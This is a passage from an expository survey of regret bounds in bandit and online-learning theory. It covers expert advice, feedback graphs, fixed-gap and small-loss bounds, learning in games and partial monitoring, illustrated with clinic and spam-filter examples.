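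The estimates are less noisy than those of Exp3 because policies share observations. For a rule that prescribes drug A, the squared estimate averages at most 5. The rules behind drug A have 0.2 of the weight, so together they contribute at most 1 to the noise term of the regret bound. The same holds for each of the other drugs. The noise term therefore has a factor of K instead of N:

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηKT/2.

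With the best η, the regret bound is √(2KT ln N), or about 9,600 for 100 policies, ten actions and a million rounds. If the clinic ran Exp3 and treated the 100 policies as unrelated, the bound would be about 30,300.

The logarithm in Exp4's bound can't be right for every N, because if N = K and each policy always recommends its own action, the problem is an ordinary bandit with minimax regret of order √(KT). Kale (2013), in *Multiarmed Bandits With Limited Expert Advice*, studied a more general problem in which the learner may consult only M of the N policies in each round. The 2014 version of this work implies an upper bound of order √(KT ln(N/K)) when the learner consults all of them and N is at least 2K. For M = 1, Kale's early lower bound is of order √(NT/ln K), which is within a factor of √(ln K) of √(NT) even though there are only K actions.

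The improved algorithm adapts the power rule of INF to the ratio N/K. When N = K, it is the inverse-square rule that removed the logarithm for ordinary bandits. As N/K grows, the power rises and the rule approaches Hedge's exponential one. In the version of Cesa-Bianchi, Eldowa and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice*, the power is about 3.7 for 100 policies and ten actions. Their explicit bound for N ≥ K is

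2√(eKT(2 + ln(N/K))).

This comes to 21,600 in the running example, more than twice Exp4's guarantee. Because of its constants, the new bound can be lower than Exp4's only when there are more than about 50,000 policies. As with INF, the improvement is in the rate at which the bound grows.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also give a bound that improves when the policies agree with one another. If each rule prescribes a definite drug, they measure disagreement for each patient as the number of different drugs prescribed, minus one. Let C be the average of this measure over all rounds. For C of at least 1, the bound is of order √(CT(1 + ln(N/C))). If the 100 rules split among three drugs on average, this is about 3,100, compared with 5,500 if the rules together prescribed all ten drugs for every patient. These figures leave out a constant factor of about 100, so the comparison is more meaningful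 than either figure.

### Why the matching lower bound took so long

Embedding problems of known difficulty gives a simple lower bound. An ordinary bandit problem with K actions gives √(KT), and a full-information problem gives √(T ln N). Their sum is much smaller than √(KT ln N) when K and N are both large.

In 2016 Yevgeny Seldin and Gábor Lugosi raised the lower bound to order √(KT × (ln N)/(ln K)). To illustrate their construction with 100 rules and ten drugs, suppose half the clinic's patients are under sixty and half are over, and knowing the best drug for one group doesn't help find the best drug for the other. The 100 rules cover every way to assign one drug to each group. The clinic therefore faces two separate bandits with ten actions and 500,000 rounds each, and its regret is of order 2 × √(10 × 500,000), or about 4,500. In general, N policies are enough for (ln N)/(ln K) separate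 bandits, each with an equal share of the rounds.

Seldin and Lugosi conjectured that their bound was tight. For N = 100 and K = 10, it is close to √(KT ln(N/K)), which is about 4,800. The difference between the two grows with K. With a million policies and 1,000 actions, the factor (ln N)/(ln K) in their bound is 2, while ln(N/K) is 6.9.

Two 2024 papers, one by Shinji Ito and the other by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, proved the larger bound for restricted learners. These learners must pick a policy before seeing any recommendations, and the environment then carries out that policy's recommendation. The algorithm behind the upper bound can work under this restriction, so its rate is the best a restricted learner can achieve.

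The proof by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues fails for an unrestricted learner, which chooses its own action. It splits the policies into groups and gives each group two actions, one that always has loss 0 and one that always has loss 1. A good policy usually recommends the action with loss 0. A restricted learner has to work out which policy is good, but an unrestricted learner could ignore the policies and keep playing an action with loss 0. They conjectured that the bound holds without the restriction, but proving this needed a different construction.

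### Batches of policies and one special batch

Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025) gave that construction in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice*. Together with Kale's upper bound, their result shows that the minimax regret is Θ(√(KT ln(N/K))) for N ≥ 2K, where Θ means that the upper and lower bounds agree up to constant factors. This holds when the horizon T is at least of order K ln(N/K). For shorter horizons, regret is proportional to T.

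The construction pairs the actions and assigns a batch of policies to each pair. For example, 11 actions and 101 policies give five pairs and five batches of 20 policies, with one action and one policy left over. Each policy recommends one of its batch's two actions by a coin flip. In every round, exactly one action in each pair has loss 0 and the other has loss 1.

In an ordinary batch, the correct action is also a coin flip, so every policy is right half the time. In a special batch, one policy is right with probability ½ + ε. The adversary makes at most one batch special, and the learner doesn't know which batch it is or which policy in it is better. The leftover action loses with probability ½ − ε/2, so it is worse than following the better policy in a special batch but better than following any policy in an ordinary one. It is therefore the best choice when no batch is special.

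A learner with low regret must find the special batch, because every round played elsewhere adds at least ε/2 to its regret. Chase and colleagues show that if regret is below εT/1000, then with probability at least 99 per cent the learner plays the special batch in three quarters of its rounds. One can then identify that batch as the one the learner played most often. A lower bound on the time needed to identify the batch therefore gives a lower bound on regret.

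#### Judging one batch

Suppose there is only one batch, with n policies. When the learner plays either action of the pair, it finds out which of the two was correct, and therefore which of the n policies were right. The learner thus has full information within a batch. It still needs about (ln n)/ε² rounds to tell whether the batch is special, because until then the luckiest policy in an ordinary batch looks much like a special one.

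To prove this, Chase and colleagues use a bound from Ito's paper. They compare the data from an ordinary batch with the data from a batch in which one of the n policies, chosen at random, is special. After t rounds, the KL divergence between the two is at most

((1 + 4ε²)^t − 1)/n.

If the learner knew which policy might be special, n would be 1, and the evidence would become noticeable after roughly 1/(4ε²) rounds. With n candidates, the bound stays small until (1 + 4ε²)^t is comparable to n, which takes about (ln n)/(4ε²) rounds. For 20 policies and ε = 0.01, this is about 7,500.

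The division by n comes from averaging over the candidate policies. Each policy's likelihood ratio is the probability of the data if that policy is special, divided by the probability if none is. This ratio has expected value (1 + 4ε²)^t for the policy that is special and 1 for each of the other n − 1 policies. The data as a whole don't look unusual until the one growing ratio outweighs all the others combined.

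#### From one batch to many

Playing one batch reveals nothing about the outcomes in another, so with k batches the learner should need k times as many rounds as with one. It might need fewer if all the recommendations changed in every round, because it sees every batch's recommendations before it chooses and could play a batch only when that batch's recommendations were especially informative.

The adversary adapts to the learner so that waiting doesn't give the learner a better opportunity. It draws new recommendations for a batch only after the learner has played one of the batch's two actions, and repeats the old ones until then. Each batch is therefore like a separate game that pauses whenever the learner leaves it.

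A learner needs on the order of k(ln n)/ε² rounds to find the special batch among k batches, as many as k separate judgements require. If it needed fewer, it would on average spend too few rounds on at least one batch. One could then use this learner to judge that batch alone, by simulating the other batches with coin flips and moving the real game forward only when the learner plays the real batch. This would judge a single batch faster than the divergence bound allows.

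This number exceeds T if we choose ε of order √(k(ln n)/T). The learner then can't identify the special batch in time, and its regret is of order εT = √(kT ln n). Since k is about K/2 and n is about 2N/K, this is the rate √(KT ln(N/K)). In this construction, K counts the places where a good policy could be, and ln(N/K) measures how hard it is to check each place.

The theorem's constant is tiny. The proof gives a lower bound of √(kT ln(n/10))/100,000, which is about 0.02 in the running example. The random coins from the full-information case give a much larger bound. In each round, one of two actions is correct at random, and each policy recommends one of the two by a coin flip. No learner does better than guessing, while the best of the 100 policies beats guessing by about 1,254. Together with Exp4's upper bound, this puts the minimax regret for 100 policies and ten actions between 1,254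 and 9,600.

The proof relies on recommendations that react to the learner, so it leaves open whether an oblivious adversary can force the same rate. Earlier lower bounds for unrestricted learners, including that of Seldin and Lugosi, hold for oblivious adversaries. Chase and colleagues conjecture that theirs does too, and that the oblivious adversary from Ito's 2024 paper would be enough. If they are wrong, the true rate against an oblivious adversary would still be within a factor of about √(ln K) of the rate they proved.

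### When the number of policies counts in full

For N ≤ K, the minimax regret is Θ(√(NT)) because N policies can recommend N different actions in every round, so the problem contains an ordinary N-armed bandit. Once N exceeds K, at least two policies must agree whenever each recommends a single action, and additional policies increase the regret only logarithmically.

With ten actions and a million rounds, the rate is about 3,200 for ten policies, 4,800 for 100 and 8,300 for 10,000. If the policies had nothing in common, √(NT) would rise from 3,200 to 100,000 over the same range. The table shows how much the feedback matters for 100 policies, ignoring constant factors.

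| What the learner sees in each round | Order of regret | N = 100, K = 10, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reward of the policy it plays | √(NT) | 10,000 |
| All recommendations, and the reward of the action it takes | √(KT ln(N/K)) | 4,800 |
| The rewards of all policies | √(T ln N) | 2,100 |

### Feedback graphs

On any given day, two treatment rules that prescribe the same drug reveal each other's result. One can draw this as a graph, with a point for each rule and a line between two rules if playing one reveals the loss of the other. Shie Mannor and Ohad Shamir introduced a general model of this kind in 2011. In the basic version, the lines can form any pattern, and the learner always sees the loss of the policy it plays. (Without some such guarantee, regret can grow as T^(2/3) or even in proportion to T.)

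The independence number α of a graph is the size of the largest set of policies in which no line joins any two. If the graph has no lines, α = N and the learner has bandit feedback, while if lines join every pair of policies, α = 1 and the learner has full information. Suppose 100 policies form ten groups of ten, and playing one policy reveals the losses of its whole group. Then α = 10, because a set without lines can contain at most one policy from each group.

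In the analysis of exponential weights, α replaces N in the noise term. Let pᵢ be the probability that the learner plays policy i, and Pᵢ the probability that it sees policy i's loss, either directly or through a neighbour. Policy i then contributes at most pᵢ/Pᵢ to the noise. The policy with the smallest Pᵢ and its neighbours together contribute at most 1, because their probabilities of being played add up to Pᵢ and each has at least that probability of being seen. We then remove these policies and repeat the argument with the rest. No line joins the policies with the smallest Pᵢ from different steps, so the process ends after at most α steps and the total noise is at most α. The regret is then at most √(2αT ln N).

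The logarithm is again too large in some cases, since it should vanish when α = N. *On the Minimax Regret for Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Eldowa, Cesari and colleagues, 2023) reduced the upper bound to order √(αT(1 + ln(N/α))) by tuning the power rule to N/α. This gives the known rates for full information at α = 1 and for bandits at α = N. The bound also covers graphs that change from round to round, with α replaced by its average, even if the learner doesn't see the graph before it plays.

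Eldowa and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order √(αT × (ln N)/(ln α)) for α ≥ 2, using graphs that change over time. Their construction is like the clinic with two age groups. In that example, the rules that prescribe the same drug to today's patient form a group, so the grouping changes with the patient's age.

For a graph that stays fixed, the independence number alone doesn't determine the logarithm. Chen, He and Zhang (2023), in *On Interpolating Experts and Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied policies in separate groups of sizes m₁, m₂ and so on, where playing a policy reveals its whole group. For long enough horizons, they proved that the minimax regret is

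Θ(√(T × Σ ln(mⱼ + 1))),

where the sum runs over the groups. Ten groups of ten policies give about 4,900 for a million rounds. One group of 91 policies and nine policies on their own also make ten groups, but the result is only 3,300. Most of the policies are then in a single group, where the learner can compare them all at once.

Their lower bound adds up the number of rounds needed to check each group. If every policy is a fair coin, a learner must check every group to confirm that no policy is better by ε, and a group of m policies requires on the order of ln(m + 1)/ε² rounds. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues built their restricted lower bound on this result, and the batches of Chase and colleagues have the same structure.

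### Large graphs and short horizons

Papers on feedback graphs often state the minimax rate as √(αT), up to logarithms. Kocák and Carpentier (2023) point out in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* that Mannor and Shamir proved the lower bound, 0.06√(αT), only for T ≥ 374α³. With α = 100, their proof requires at least 374 million rounds.

The natural proof of the lower bound takes α policies, none of which reveals another's losses, makes one slightly better than the rest, and gives every policy outside this set much larger losses. A learner that stays within the set faces an ordinary bandit with α arms. But a bad policy outside the set might reveal the losses of many policies inside it. Playing such a policy adds a lot of regret. The information can justify that regret over a short horizon, but over a long one the learner does better by testing the good policies directly.

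Kocák and Carpentier give the example of a hub, one policy that reveals the losses of all the others, while the others reveal only their own. A learner can play the hub for m rounds and then commit to the policy that looks best. The first m rounds add at most m to the regret. The resulting estimates are off by about 1/√m, so the remaining rounds add about T/√m. Setting m = T^(2/3) makes both terms about T^(2/3). With one hub, 1,000 other policies (so α = 1,000) and a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, whereas √(αT) is about 31,600. The hub strategy has the better rate whenever T is below α³.

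For a general graph, the learner may do better to test some policies directly and use hubs for others. Suppose the example also includes 50 policies that can only be tested by playing them. Testing these adds about √(50T), or 7,100, to the regret, and using the hub for the other 1,000 adds 10,000. The total of about 17,000 is still well below √(αT), which is now 32,400.

Kocák and Carpentier define a quantity R* that captures this choice. Given any set of promising policies, the learner divides it into two groups, testing the first by playing policies in the set and the second by playing policies outside it. If d₁ policies suffice to reveal the whole first group and d₂ suffice to reveal the whole second group, the regret for that split is counted as the larger of √(d₁T) and d₂^(1/3) × T^(2/3). The learner chooses the split with the lowest regret, and R* is this regret for the set of promising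 policies where it is highest.

They prove that the minimax regret equals R* up to logarithmic factors for every horizon and every graph in which the learner sees its own loss. Their upper bound has a constant of 240,000 and several powers of ln N, so it describes how regret grows rather than how large it is. When T ≥ α³, R* equals √(αT), so the usual rate is correct. With α = 100, this requires at least a million rounds.

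## Fixed gaps and small losses: when the worst case does not occur

The proof of the √(NT) lower bound uses environments where the best policy is only slightly better than the others and rewards are as noisy as a coin flip. A clinic might instead have one treatment rule that is clearly better than the others, or one that almost never fails. Regret can then be far lower than √(NT), although some conditions that sound helpful don't help a learner with bandit feedback.

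### A fixed gap and a growing horizon

Suppose each policy's rewards come from a fixed distribution, and the gaps stay the same as T grows. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved that any reasonable learner then has a regret of at least

(1 − o(1)) × ln T × Σᵢ Δᵢ/KL(i, best).

The sum runs over all policies with a positive gap. KL(i, best) is the divergence between policy i's reward distribution and the best policy's, and o(1) vanishes as T grows. "Reasonable" means the learner's regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T in every environment of the class. This excludes, for example, a learner that always plays policy 1.

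If one treatment cures 40 per cent of patients and another cures 60 per cent, the divergence is 0.081, and the constant in front of ln T is 0.2/0.081, or about 2.5. In the long run, each tenfold increase in the number of patients then means losing at least about six more recoveries.

The proof changes one policy so that it becomes the best, here by raising the worse treatment's cure rate from 40 to just over 60 per cent. A reasonable learner must now use this treatment for almost everybody, so the probability that it uses it only a few times can be little more than 1/T. A typical record with n uses of the treatment is about e^(n × KL) times as likely at the old cure rate as at the new one. If n is well below (ln T)/KL, this factor is well below T. If such records were common at the old rate, their probability at the new rate would therefore be far above 1/T, which exceeds the limit for a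 reasonable learner. So in the original environment the learner must use the worse treatment about (ln T)/KL times, and each use adds Δ to its regret.

Lai and Robbins also constructed a learner that attains the bound. It considers the policies in turn and computes an optimistic estimate of each one's mean. If the estimate is at least as high as the current leader's observed average, the learner plays that policy, and otherwise it plays the leader. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) credits Lai and Robbins with introducing this estimate as the "upper confidence bound".

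The lower bound for fixed gaps grows faster with the number of policies than the minimax bound does. With 99 fair coins and one that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, it is about 485 × ln T. Doubling the number of policies roughly doubles this bound but raises √(NT) by only 41 per cent.

### Two coins and a million rounds

Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, contrast the √(NT) bound with the Lai–Robbins bound. The √(NT) bound needs only one hard environment, which can be chosen separately for each learner and horizon. The Lai–Robbins bound applies to all reasonable learners in every environment, but the environment is fixed before T grows. A learner's regret can therefore grow logarithmically in each environment, even though at every horizon some environments have gaps so small that the logarithmic growth hasn't started.

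For example, suppose a learner has two coins with success probabilities ½ + Δ/2 and ½ − Δ/2, and knows both probabilities but not which coin has which. A success with one coin is then exactly as informative as a failure with the other, so every round yields the same amount of evidence, and the learner can do no better than play the coin that the evidence favours so far. After t rounds, the evidence favours the wrong coin with about the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds Δ√t. The lowest possible regret, averaged over which coin is better, is Δ times the sum of these probabilities over all rounds.

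| Gap Δ | Random choice in every round | Lowest possible regret when the learner knows both probabilities | Lai–Robbins formula, (Δ/KL) × ln T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100,000 | 2.5 | 34 |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 50 | 691 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 258 | 6,908 |
| 0.0001 | 50 | 47 | 69,078 |

For T = 1,000,000, the lowest possible regret peaks at about 265, when the gap is 0.00125, or 1.25/√T. For a larger gap Δ, it levels off at 1/(2Δ), however long the learner plays. Kulkarni and Lugosi (1997) proved for two policies that at every horizon, some environment makes any learner do almost as badly as random guessing. For example, at a gap of 0.0001, even the best learner loses 47 rewards, compared with 50 for random guessing.

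In the last two rows, the Lai–Robbins formula exceeds the regret of random guessing, so it can't be a lower bound at this horizon. At a gap of 0.001, the formula exceeds that regret until about 17 million rounds. Garivier and colleagues warn against treating the formula as the value of the regret at finite T. One of their examples has six policies with success rates of 5, 4, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 per cent. For 1,000 rounds the formula gives about 112, although a learner that always played the worst policy would have a regret of only 45. They prove that in every environment regret at first grows almost linearly, while the learner can't yet tell the policies apart. The logarithmic phase comes last, and they think many applications never reach it, especially those with many policies.

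With two policies, the logarithm also disappears if the learner knows the best mean and the gap Δ. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013) showed that such a learner can keep its regret below Δ + 16/Δ at every horizon, and that regret of order 1/Δ is unavoidable. The Lai–Robbins proof fails here because it requires an environment in which the neglected policy's mean is higher than the known best mean. A learner without this knowledge can't rule out such an environment, so it has to keep checking the policy.

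### A best policy that rarely fails

Now let the gap shrink with T again, but suppose that the best treatment rule fails only one patient in a hundred. Let L* be the total loss of the best policy, where a loss is 1 minus the reward. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore (2016), in *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits*, consider all tables of losses with L*/T ≤ α, so that α caps the best policy's average loss. They prove that every learner has an expected regret of at least

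√(αNT)/27

on some table in this class. For 100 policies and a million rounds, the theorem covers values of α from about 0.0001 to ½. With α = 0.01, √(αNT) is 1,000, a tenth of √(NT).

The proof again hides one good policy among N, but the coins now have failure probabilities near α instead of ½. Their variance is about α, so their observed averages are less noisy and the learner can detect a smaller gap. The gap that remains hard to detect is ½√(α(1 − α)N/T), or about 0.0005 for α = 0.01, compared with 0.0025 for fair coins. Because the losses are random, L* could exceed αT by chance. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore therefore use α/2 instead of α in the construction and show that the probability of this is then at most 1/(32T).

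Several algorithms came within logarithmic factors of this bound. *Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret...* (Zhang, 2026) removed the last of these factors with an algorithm that has regret of order √(NL*) + N and doesn't require L* or T as input.

Zhang starts from the inverse-square rule that removed the logarithm from the ordinary bandit bound. Rarely played policies prevent that rule from benefiting from small losses. Suppose that only one policy has a loss in some round, and the learner plays it with probability p. The learner's expected loss is then p, but the noise in its estimate adds a term proportional to √p to the regret bound. When p is 1/10,000, √p is a hundred times as large as p. The bound can therefore grow while the learner loses almost nothing. Zhang's algorithm avoids this by not playing a policy in any round where its probability would be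 too small. It also slightly increases the denominators in the loss estimates so that no single estimate becomes huge. Its learning rate depends on the learner's losses so far rather than on the number of rounds.

### One policy that is best in every round

With full information, it helps even more if one policy is best in every round. Subtracting the smallest loss in each round from all the losses in that round doesn't change the regret, and it leaves the best policy with a total loss of zero. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore point out that an algorithm published by Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz in 2007 then has regret of order ln N, regardless of T.

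With bandit feedback, the worst-case regret is provably still at least √((N − 1)T)/504 once T is large enough compared with N. A more direct analysis reportedly improves this bound to √(NT)/30.

A clinic may have good and bad days that affect every treatment rule equally. In Gerchinovitz and Lattimore's construction, all policies share a random loss in each round, with a mean of ½ and a standard deviation of about 0.21. One or two policies have a small fixed advantage, which is subtracted from their loss. The best policy is the same in every round, and seeing every rule's result on a single day would reveal it. But the clinic sees only one result per day, so it can't tell whether a good result came from the rule or from the day.

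With full information, a learner's regret can shrink in proportion to the range of the losses within each round. The same construction shows that this does not hold with bandit feedback, where the worst-case regret remains of order √(NT) even if the range is as small as 0.22√((N − 1)/T), which is about 0.002 in the running example. The small-loss bound doesn't help in this construction either, because the best policy's average loss is close to ½.

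Low variation in losses over time is more useful. Here α is instead a cap on the average, across policies, of the variance of each policy's losses over the T rounds. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore's lower bound is then √(αNT)/25. The upper bound they compare it with is larger by a factor of N²√(ln T), and they conjecture that the upper bound is the loose one.

### Full information and regret that stops growing

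With full information, random rewards and a fixed gap, regret doesn't grow with T at all. Let the learner always play the policy with the highest total reward so far. By Hoeffding's inequality, a given worse policy is ahead of the best one after t rounds with probability at most e^(−Δ²t/2). The probability that any worse policy is ahead is at most N times as large. These probabilities fall so fast that their sum over all rounds is finite. If all the worse policies have the same gap, the regret is at most about

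(2 ln N + 2)/Δ.

For 100 policies and a gap of 0.1, this is 112 at every horizon. With bandit feedback, the Lai–Robbins formula for 99 fair coins and one coin that is better by the same gap gives about 6,700 at a million rounds, and this figure keeps growing with the horizon. The two differ because a learner with full information can keep checking the other policies without playing them. According to Gerchinovitz and Lattimore, the 2007 algorithm also has bounded regret in this case, with high probability, so the learner doesn't need to know in advance that the rewards are random.

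Curved losses give constant regret even against an adversary. Suppose the policies are weather forecasters who each announce a probability of rain, and the learner may announce any probability. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Say two forecasters announce 0.4 and 0.6. If it rains, their losses are 0.36 and 0.16, so a learner that picks one of them at random has an expected loss of 0.26. A learner that announces the average, 0.5, has a loss of 0.25. Whenever the forecasts differ, the average forecast has a smaller squared loss than a random choice among them has on average.

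This removes the term in Hedge's regret bound that grows with T. In the proof for Hedge, the total weight shrinks in each round by the average of e^(−η × loss), and an extra η²/8 appears in the exponent because the learner chooses at random among policies with different losses. For squared loss and η ≤ ½, the function e^(−η × loss) is concave in the forecast. Its average over the forecasters is therefore at most its value at their weighted average forecast. If the learner announces this weighted average, the extra η²/8 disappears, which leaves

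regret ≤ (ln N)/η.

With η = ½, the regret is at most 2 ln N. For 100 forecasters, this bound is about 9, compared with 1,517 for Hedge over a million rounds. The improvement requires averaging the policies' answers, which isn't always possible. A clinic that must give a patient either drug A or drug B can only choose between them at random, so its expected loss is the average of the two drugs' losses.

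### Algorithms for random and adversarial rewards

A learner with bandit feedback often doesn't know whether its rewards are random with fixed gaps or less regular. An algorithm designed for random rewards can fail badly when conditions change, while one designed for an adversary may not achieve logarithmic regret when the rewards are random. Best-of-both-worlds algorithms have regret of order √(NT), up to logarithms, against an adversary and of order log T for random rewards with fixed gaps.

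Sébastien Bubeck and Aleksandrs Slivkins introduced the idea in 2012. Their algorithm begins with a method for random rewards and switches to an adversarial one when it detects signs of an adversary, according to *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025). *Heavy-tailed Linear Bandits* (2025) finds that algorithms that never test or switch usually adapt better to intermediate cases, such as random rewards that an adversary has partly corrupted.

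Tsallis-INF, the inverse-square rule with a learning rate that falls as 1/√t, is of this simpler kind. Let pᵢ(t) be the probability that it plays policy i in round t. Ito, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*, start from a bound by Zimmert and Seldin, which in simplified form is

regret ≤ C × Σₜ Σᵢ √(pᵢ(t)/t).

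Here C is a constant, and the inner sum leaves out one policy, which can be the best one. Against any adversary, the square roots of the probabilities add up to at most √N. The factors 1/√t add up to at most 2√T, so the regret is at most 2C√(NT).

If the rewards are random with fixed gaps, the regret is also equal to the expected value of Σₜ Σᵢ Δᵢpᵢ(t). We can write the regret as twice itself minus itself, and use the upper bound for the first part and this equality for the second. On average over the learner's random choices,

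regret ≤ Σₜ Σᵢ ( 2C√(pᵢ(t)/t) − Δᵢpᵢ(t) ).

Each term is at most C²/(Δᵢt) for any value of pᵢ(t). Because the sum of 1/t over T rounds is about ln T, the regret is at most about C² × Σᵢ (ln T)/Δᵢ. The algorithm does not need to determine which kind of environment it is in. Zhang's algorithm achieves the small-loss bound as well as these two guarantees, and its logarithmic rate is proved for random losses with a unique best policy.

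A logarithmic bound of this kind is useless when the gaps are tiny, because its 1/Δᵢ terms become very large. The gaps are also usually unknown, so the only regret bound guaranteed before learning starts is the one of order √(NT).

The two guarantees are also for pseudo-regret. In *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, Peter Auer and Chao-Kai Chiang proved that no algorithm with logarithmic pseudo-regret on random rewards can keep its expected regret to order √T against every adaptive adversary, even if extra logarithmic factors are allowed. Such an algorithm rarely plays policies that have performed poorly, so it can take a long time to detect that one of them has improved.

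### When all players learn

Rewards can also depend on what other learners do. Suppose m players repeatedly play a fixed game in which each has N actions, and each player's regret is measured against its best single action. After every round, each player sees the expected reward of each of its own actions, given the probabilities the other players used to choose theirs. This is full information, so Hedge guarantees regret of order √(T log N) even if the other players are hostile.

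But if all players use a suitable algorithm, they change their probabilities gradually, and one round's rewards are a good prediction of the next round's. Optimistic Hedge uses this by counting the most recent losses twice. The prediction is accurate only if the players move slowly, and how they move depends on their predictions. Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, explain how Vasilis Syrgkanis and colleagues dealt with this circularity in 2015. Each player's regret bound has a positive term for changes in the player's rewards and a negative term for changes in its own strategy. A player's rewards change only when other players move, so in the sum of all players' bounds, the negative terms offset part of the positive ones. This gave a regret bound of order T^(1/4) per player, which a 2021 analysis of Optimistic Hedge reduced to order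 log⁴ T.

This cancellation controls the sum of the players' regrets, but one player's regret could still be large. A player that changes its strategy over time can do better than every fixed action, and its negative regret can then offset another player's large positive regret in the sum. Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina (2025), in *Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism*, therefore slow down a player's learning when its regret becomes too negative, and obtain regret of order m × log² N × log T for every player.

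In August 2026, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Constant Individual Regret in General Games*, removed the dependence on T. Their bound is of order m²¹ × log⁴ N, with a constant of 2¹¹². Working independently, Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism*, reduced this to m³ × log² N. Both algorithms predict the next rewards from a longer history, and the predictors become more complex as the number of players grows. Soleymani and Piliouras needed only the previous round and proved a bound of

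96√m × (2 + ln N).

For three players with 100 actions each, this bound is about 1,100, compared with about 80,000 for the bound of Abbadi and colleagues on the same reward scale. Hedge's guarantee is below 1,100 for about the first 520,000 rounds, after which the constant bound is better.

Regret that is constant in T can still be very large. *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha and Luo, 2026) reports a result by Dagan and colleagues that Optimistic Hedge with a fixed learning rate can have regret exponential in m × N when there are at least three players. Ha and Luo avoid this by lowering a player's learning rate when a smoothed version of that player's regret moves far from zero in either direction. Their regret bound is again of order √m × log N.

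These results also speed up the search for a coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over the players' joint actions such that no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. If every player's regret is at most R after T rounds, the average of their play is within R/T of such an equilibrium. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε rounds with constant regret, compared with 1/ε² with regret of order √T.

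The constant bounds hold only if all players follow the algorithm, so a player needs protection in case others don't. Abbadi and colleagues let a player switch permanently to an adversarial algorithm once its regret exceeds the constant bound. Soleymani and Piliouras instead adjust the learning rate, which adds at most 21√(T(2 + ln N)) to the regret against arbitrary opponents and changes nothing when everybody follows the algorithm. Both guarantees hold the opponents' actual play fixed, so they don't account for how the opponents would have reacted to a different policy.

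Bandit feedback rules out constant regret in general, even when everybody learns. If the other players' actions make no difference to a player's rewards, that player faces an ordinary bandit, so the √(NT) lower bound carries over. For two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, Ito and colleagues show that when both use Tsallis-INF, each has regret of order

c₁ log T + √(c₂T),

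where c₁ and c₂ depend on the game. If the game has an equilibrium in which each player always takes one action, c₂ is zero and the regret is logarithmic. However, c₁ grows as the gaps shrink, which is how this result fits with the √(NT) bound.

*Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) also uses Tsallis-INF and proves a logarithmic regret bound for such games that holds against arbitrary opponents. Its benchmark is easier, because it compares the learner only with the single action that has the best guaranteed reward. If the opponent plays badly, another action might have earned much more, but that difference doesn't count as regret.

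## Outcomes hidden by the feedback: games with √T, T^(2/3) and linear regret

In nearly all the problems so far, the learner has seen at least its own reward. A spam filter often doesn't, because if it moves a message to the spam folder and nobody looks there, it never finds out whether the message was legitimate. Theorists call such problems partial monitoring. In each round, the learner picks one of K actions while the adversary picks an outcome, such as "legitimate" or "spam". A loss matrix gives the learner's loss for each combination of action and outcome, and a signal matrix gives what the learner sees. The learner knows both matrices from the start and competes with the best single action, so N = K.

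Suppose a user opens everything in the inbox and nothing in the spam folder. The two matrices, side by side, are then:

| Action | Loss if legitimate | Loss if spam | Signal if legitimate | Signal if spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | 0 | 1 | "legitimate" | "spam" |
| Spam folder | 1 | 0 | nothing | nothing |

*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) describes this delivered-mail game as apple tasting. A grower can taste an apple to find out whether it is rotten, but can't then sell it.

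In the label game, the filter gets no feedback on either folder, but it can ask the user about a message at a price c:

| Action | Loss if legitimate | Loss if spam | Signal if legitimate | Signal if spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | 0 | 1 | nothing | nothing |
| Spam folder | 1 | 0 | nothing | nothing |
| Ask | c | c | "legitimate" | "spam" |

Bandit feedback is the special case in which the two matrices are identical. With full information, every signal reveals the losses of all actions.

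### Cells and neighbours

Suppose a fraction s of all messages is spam. Choosing the inbox then loses s per message on average and choosing the spam folder loses 1 − s, so the inbox is better when s is below ½. An action's cell is the set of outcome distributions for which it has the lowest expected loss. In the delivered-mail game, the inbox's cell runs from s = 0 to ½ and the spam folder's cell runs from ½ to 1.

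In the label game, the cells depend on the loss for asking. If that loss is ¼, asking is the best action for s between ¼ and ¾, because either guess would lose more than ¼ on average. If the loss is 0.6, asking is never the best action, so its cell is empty.

Two actions are neighbours if their cells share a boundary. When asking has a loss of ¼, the inbox and the spam folder are both neighbours of asking but not of each other. When the loss is 0.6, they are neighbours of each other. With three outcomes, the distributions form a triangle divided into polygonal cells, and neighbouring cells must share part of an edge, not just a corner.

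The adversary can choose a distribution close to a shared boundary, so that the gap between the two neighbours is small and the learner has to find out which side the distribution is on. The difficulty of the game depends on which actions provide that information.

### Global and local observability

To choose between two actions, the learner needs only the difference between their losses. Write ℓ(a, o) for the loss of action a under outcome o. A game is globally observable if, for every pair of neighbours a and b, there are weights w such that

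ℓ(a, o) − ℓ(b, o) = Σ_c w(c, signal of c under o)

for every outcome o. The sum runs over all actions c. The learner can then estimate the difference by playing every action with some probability and dividing the weight for the signal it sees by that probability, much as Exp3 does with rewards.

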